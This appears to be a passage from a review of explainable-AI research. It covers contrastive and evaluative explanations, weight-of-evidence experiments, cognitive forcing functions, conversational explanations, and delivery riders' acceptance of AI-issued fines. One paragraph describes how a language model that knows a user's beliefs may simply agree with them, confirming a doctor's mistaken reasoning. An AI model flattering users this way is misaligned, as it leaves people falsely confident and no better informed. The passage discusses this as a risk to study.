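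Another proposal is to show the second most likely answer with its own explanation. For the film review that quotes a hostile critic and then calls the film wonderful, the display would show "positive" beside "negative" and highlight "wonderful", giving the reader a reason to reread the text. Jin, Li and Hamarneh base this on a theory of reasoning in which people judge other people's arguments better than they produce their own, and look for inconsistencies to avoid being misled. Bansal and colleagues' pilot with beer reviews is consistent with this proposal, since people accepted fewer errors when the highlights covered both sides. However, a second explanation also raises doubts about correct answers.

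The researchers also want to build uncertainty into the explanation, because a separate uncertainty figure next to a heat map could overload or confuse users. A caption might read "irregular outline, but the image is blurred here", so the doctor can see where the doubt comes from. That wording helps only if the network makes more errors on blurred scans, which the developer can measure.

Finally, they propose telling users how often explanations mislead, much as developers already report how often a model is wrong. In the earlier example, a network is right 90% of the time and its explanations look convincing for 80% of its answers, whether right or wrong. Its developer could truthfully report that 8% of all answers are wrong and convincingly explained, that 10% of convincing explanations come with wrong answers, or that 80% of wrong answers come with convincing explanations. The choice matters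 because 8% sounds much less alarming than 80%. A doctor also needs to know how often right answers come with convincing explanations. Here that is 80% too, so the explanations don't help the doctor spot wrong answers.

A warning can also make people distrust a reliable model. In Adebayo and colleagues' study, among people who saw only the predictions, a warning about false cues lowered the rating of a reliable classifier but not of a faulty one.

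### Evidence for and against each option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposed a larger change, called evaluative AI. The system does not have to recommend anything. It can rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, and the user can ask for the evidence for and against any option. A doctor might learn that diseases A and C are the most probable, and then look at the evidence for and against each. Miller expects this to help because people tend to make decisions by narrowing the options intuitively and then weighing the pros and cons of those that remain. A single recommendation interrupts that process by fixing attention on one option.

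*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a web tool for skin cancer images that shows users the positive and negative evidence for each possible diagnosis, in terms of concepts instead of pixels.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on house prices. Their system calculates how strongly each feature of a house counts for or against a price range:

weight of evidence = log (share of houses in this range with the feature / share of other houses with the feature)

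Suppose that 60% of high-priced houses are well built, compared with 20% of the others. Good construction has a weight of log 3, or about +1.10, for "high price". If 10% of high-priced houses are very old, compared with 40% of the others, being very old has a weight of log 0.25, or about −1.39. For a very old, well-built house the total is −0.29, which is slight evidence against a high price. A user can also discount a feature. Le and colleagues mention a skin image in which dense hair gets a high weight, and a doctor who knows that hair is irrelevant can ignore that weight.

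In one study, 302 people rated how likely it was that each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The AI was wrong about six of the houses. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it, another saw the same evidence without the prediction, and the third saw the evidence for all three price ranges without a prediction.

| Result | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence only | Evidence for all three prices |
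|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's answer when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Chose another answer when the AI was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Error score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Minutes taken | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Seeing the evidence for every price range led people to follow fewer of the AI's errors, gave the best error score and took no longer. The group that saw evidence without knowing which price it supported rejected 41.3% of the right answers. In a second experiment, 95 people explained their choices in writing, and those shown evidence this way often ignored it and judged from the house's features.

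The written comments also suggest that showing evidence for several options can convey uncertainty without a separate figure, as Jin, Li and Hamarneh hoped. One participant noticed that "low" and "medium" had about the same amount of evidence on each side and said both could be right.

Whether the trade is worth making depends on how often the AI is wrong. Le and colleagues used an AI that was wrong half the time, which favours any design that makes people follow it less. People who saw the full evidence handled 61% of the AI's answers correctly, compared with 54% for those who saw a prediction. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted and rejected its answers at the same rates, they would handle 73% correctly with the full evidence and 77% with the prediction. The two designs would do equally well if the AI were right about 76% of the time. That figure would be lower if the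 measure were how often people chose the right price, because someone who rejects a wrong price can still choose the other wrong one. These are rough estimates, since people might behave differently with a better AI.

The experiment had no unaided group, so it doesn't show how many of the people who chose the AI's wrong answer would have chosen it anyway.

Users can still work out the AI's recommendation when it is hidden. When the three price ranges are equally common, the system predicts the one with the highest total weight of evidence, so a user who adds up the evidence will reach the same answer. If the AI is confidently wrong, the evidence is wrong in the same direction. For one house, all the evidence about "medium" supported it, and there was strong evidence against "high". Every participant chose "medium", but the right answer was "high".

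Kornowicz (2024) got a less encouraging result in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts such as age, education and working hours. Participants could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accurate estimates. In a pretest, people had trouble understanding bar charts of the evidence, so he added written descriptions that GPT-4o produced from the numbers. One group had to click separate buttons to see the evidence for and against a high income, which comes closest to Miller's proposal.

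| Help | Error score (lower is better) | Seconds per estimate | Reported mental load (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 | 0.26 |
| The AI's estimate | 0.173 | 41 | 0.28 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 | 0.29 |
| The AI's estimate and the evidence | 0.201 | 57 | 0.27 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 | 0.28 |

Someone who always answered 50% would have scored 0.25, only a little worse than the group with evidence on request. But the differences in error score were not significant (p = .154). Each person made only four estimates, and Kornowicz planned the study to detect medium-sized effects, so it could easily have missed a small one in either direction. All three groups that could see evidence took significantly longer than the people with no help or only the AI's estimate, though they didn't report more mental effort.

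About 63% of the people with the buttons opened both sides of the evidence every time, usually within a few seconds of each other. When Kornowicz asked how they had decided, they mentioned an average of 1.6 of the individual's characteristics, compared with 3.1 among people who worked alone. He suspects that they relied on the AI for some of their thinking. They may also have mentioned fewer because they could write about the AI instead.

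The two experiments are hard to compare. Le and colleagues showed the evidence by default, used only six features and measured how people responded to the AI's errors. Kornowicz made people ask for the evidence and reported overall scores, without separating cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. His participants may have followed fewer of the AI's errors and rejected more of its right answers, and the overall scores would not show either change. Neither study involved experts making decisions with serious consequences, the setting Miller had in mind. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, adds that weighing evidence takes more effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation because it is easier.

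### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing functions are interface features that interrupt people so that they think about a problem before accepting an answer. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a compulsory pause serves the same purpose. An AI system can ask for the user's own decision first, delay its answer by 30 seconds, or show the answer only on request. The 35 neurosurgeons who graded gliomas before seeing the network's suggestion used the first of these designs.

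Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested such designs on about 200 crowdworkers, according to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*. People followed the AI's wrong advice less often than with ordinary explanations, but Kornowicz notes that their overall performance was no better. Participants tended to find the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome.

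Leaving out part of an explanation is another way to make people think. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network of points and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Some got only the AI's suggestion, some also got a full explanation, and some got a partial one. The partial explanations reduced overreliance. In both tasks, as with the mazes in Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiments, users can check the answer directly, and a partial explanation leaves some of that checking to them. Partial explanations may work less well for a glioma, where users have no direct way to fill the gap.

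*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested forcing on longer work. An AI system wrote a plan and then a draft for each of five writing tasks, such as summarising product reviews or reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained an error that carried over into the draft. One had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step and one included irrelevant steps. The 214 participants judged how ready each draft was for use and wrote feedback, so the researchers could see who had noticed the error.

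Before giving feedback, one group of participants had to pick out the assumptions behind at least one step of the plan. A second group had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

In the raw figures, the assumptions exercise led to the lowest rate of overreliance and the what-if exercise to the highest, a significant difference. But neither group differed significantly from the people who did no exercise, so it is unclear from these figures whether any prompt is better than none.

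A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the raw figures on which prompt helps. In this analysis, the odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high after the assumptions exercise as without any exercise. The odds were also higher for plans with errors, although raw accuracy was lower on those plans. One possible reason is that the analysis counted accurate feedback as inaccurate and vice versa, in which case it would favour the assumptions exercise.

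The exercises didn't increase people's reported mental load for the tasks as a whole. In separate interviews with 12 people, both exercises prompted participants to return to source documents they had skipped, which is useful whatever the effect on scores. But some disliked the what-if questions, and one called them "more mental work than I expected".

User ratings were a poor guide to which exercise worked. Participants rated the combination of both exercises significantly more helpful than either one alone, but they detected errors no better with it than with no exercise. A developer who chose a design by user ratings would have picked the longest one and gained no measurable benefit.

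Forcing also has a drawback that a short experiment can't show. Study participants have to complete the exercise, while a doctor may find a way around it. According to Communications of the ACM, Louise David and colleagues at Radboud University reviewed more than 100 studies and found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. A fair trial of a forcing design would run for weeks and record how often people type a careless first judgment just to see the AI's answer.

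### Explanations that answer questions

The methods described so far give all users the same explanation, whatever they have failed to understand. Language models let people ask follow-up questions. A nurse might ask why a dose is lower than last month's, then whether the answer would change if the patient stopped taking another drug.

Afroogh and colleagues describe a review by Hoffman that supports this approach. Starting with 165 articles, Hoffman selected 34 systems from 2019 to 2021 that generated explanations. He sorted the explanations into seven kinds, ranging from surface features and examples of success or failure, through accounts of the AI's reasoning and diagnoses of its failures, to exploration and interactive adaptation. He concluded that interactive adaptation contributes most to people's understanding of a system and that developers use it least. The systems predate modern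 chatbots, and a classification of explanations can't show how much interactive ones would improve people's predictions or decisions.

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Been Kim and colleagues propose that the model take the initiative, working out over several turns what the user knows and using that to help the user understand the model better. If a developer believes that a model ignores variable names, for example, the model might show a case in which renaming a variable changes its answer. Kim and colleagues argue that people should develop such methods now, while models are still largely cooperative and mostly don't know more than people do.

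Meske and colleagues apply a similar idea to care work. The nurses they studied differed in qualifications and first languages, so one fixed text would not suit them all. The researchers wrote ten design principles for narrative explanations that adapt to the reader and drew five mock-up screens to illustrate them. They did not measure whether the screens improved nurses' decisions.

An explanation that adapts to its reader is hard to test. Kim and colleagues point out that the user's replies become part of the method, which limits automatic evaluation, although language models can partly stand in for users. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) argues that the result also depends on how the conversation unfolds, so researchers find it hard to repeat the result or isolate the cause of an effect. It also warns that a model may make further errors when it describes its own limitations.

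A model with information about its user's beliefs could also use it to agree with the user. If a doctor's question implies that the tumour's outline settled the grade, a model that tends to agree will confirm it, leaving the doctor more confident but no better informed. For some questions, the interface can avoid this by running the changed input instead of asking the model to predict its own behaviour. When the nurse asks whether another drug matters, the system would remove that drug from the record, recompute the dose and show both results. Karvonen and colleagues similarly explained odd behaviour in language models by editing the prompt and counting how often the behaviour returned.

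There is little evidence on how explanations affect decisions. Kornowicz cites a 2024 study by Spatola in which a chatbot's explanations didn't improve people's results, and people often cared more about working efficiently. Another kind of test would have people question a model for ten minutes and then predict its answers to altered inputs. A second group would read the transcript of someone else's conversation, and a third would read a fixed explanation of the same length. If the first group predicted better than the second, the benefit would come from people asking their own questions. If all three groups predicted equally well but the first was the most confident, the conversation would only have made people feel better informed.

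### What delivery riders accepted

Designers may want to combine personal details, alternatives and general rules in one explanation. *Demystifying AI for the Workforce* (Yang, Lu and Cooke, 2026) tested this combination in an experiment with 1,107 gig workers from a major food delivery platform in China. Each participant considered a decision by an AI manager.

The Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo describes the decision as a fine for a late delivery and gives the wording. The researchers varied the explanation in two ways, making four combinations.

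| What varied | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Facts or a what-if | The delivery was three minutes late, so the rules required a fine | The rider could have avoided the fine by taking only orders that he could deliver on time |
| Personal detail or a general rule | This delivery was 3 minutes 15 seconds late | Late deliveries generally lead to a fine |

Riders accepted the decision more readily with a what-if than with plain facts, and more readily with personal details than with a general rule. Combining the what-if with personal details reduced these gains. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in a follow-up study with a simpler scenario.

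Combining a what-if with personal details could reduce the gain from each and still make riders more accepting of the fine than a plain explanation would. Suppose acceptance averages 4.0 out of 7 with plain facts and a general rule, and 4.5 when either a what-if or personal details are added. An average of 4.3 with both would be a smaller gain, and 3.8 would be worse than adding neither. The researchers' summary describes a smaller gain, while Dong-A Ilbo reports that the combination put riders off.

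Yang and colleagues attribute the effect to mental overload, which is plausible for people who read messages in traffic. Their piece in Journal of Management Studies, *When AI Becomes Your Boss*, contrasts a bad message, which uses terms such as "latency" and "optimal algorithm", with a good one that advises a rider called Alex to accept the next two orders within 30 seconds. But the bad message contains no what-if, so it is a better example of jargon than of the combination that caused trouble in the experiment. That combination may also have annoyed riders, because a precise record of the delay followed by advice on what the rider should have done can sound like blame, especially if the restaurant caused it. Dong-A Ilbo reports that some riders saw the fuller explanations as needless interference, which is consistent with both annoyance and overload.

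A rider might accept a fine because the message was polite, or understand the rule and still think it unfair, so acceptance doesn't measure understanding. To measure understanding, an evaluator could describe several new deliveries and ask riders which would lead to a fine. The study also found that riders who accepted the AI's decisions had a better opinion of the platform's management, so a company has a reason to choose whichever message gets the most acceptance, whether or not the fines are correct.

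As with the court rulings, a useful test would include mistakes, so half of the fines could be wrong, for instance because the restaurant handed over the food late. The researchers would count how many riders objected to the wrong fines and how many to the right ones. Personal details might do well, because a rider can compare "3 minutes 15 seconds" with his own record of the trip. The what-if explanation might do badly, because it assumes the delay was the rider's fault.

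A rider who spots the mistake may still have nobody to tell, because gig workers have little or no access to human managers when something goes wrong, according to Macquarie University's *TMI AI*. A platform could add a button for disputing the recorded times. An evaluator could then count how many wrong fines riders get cancelled with each kind of explanation.
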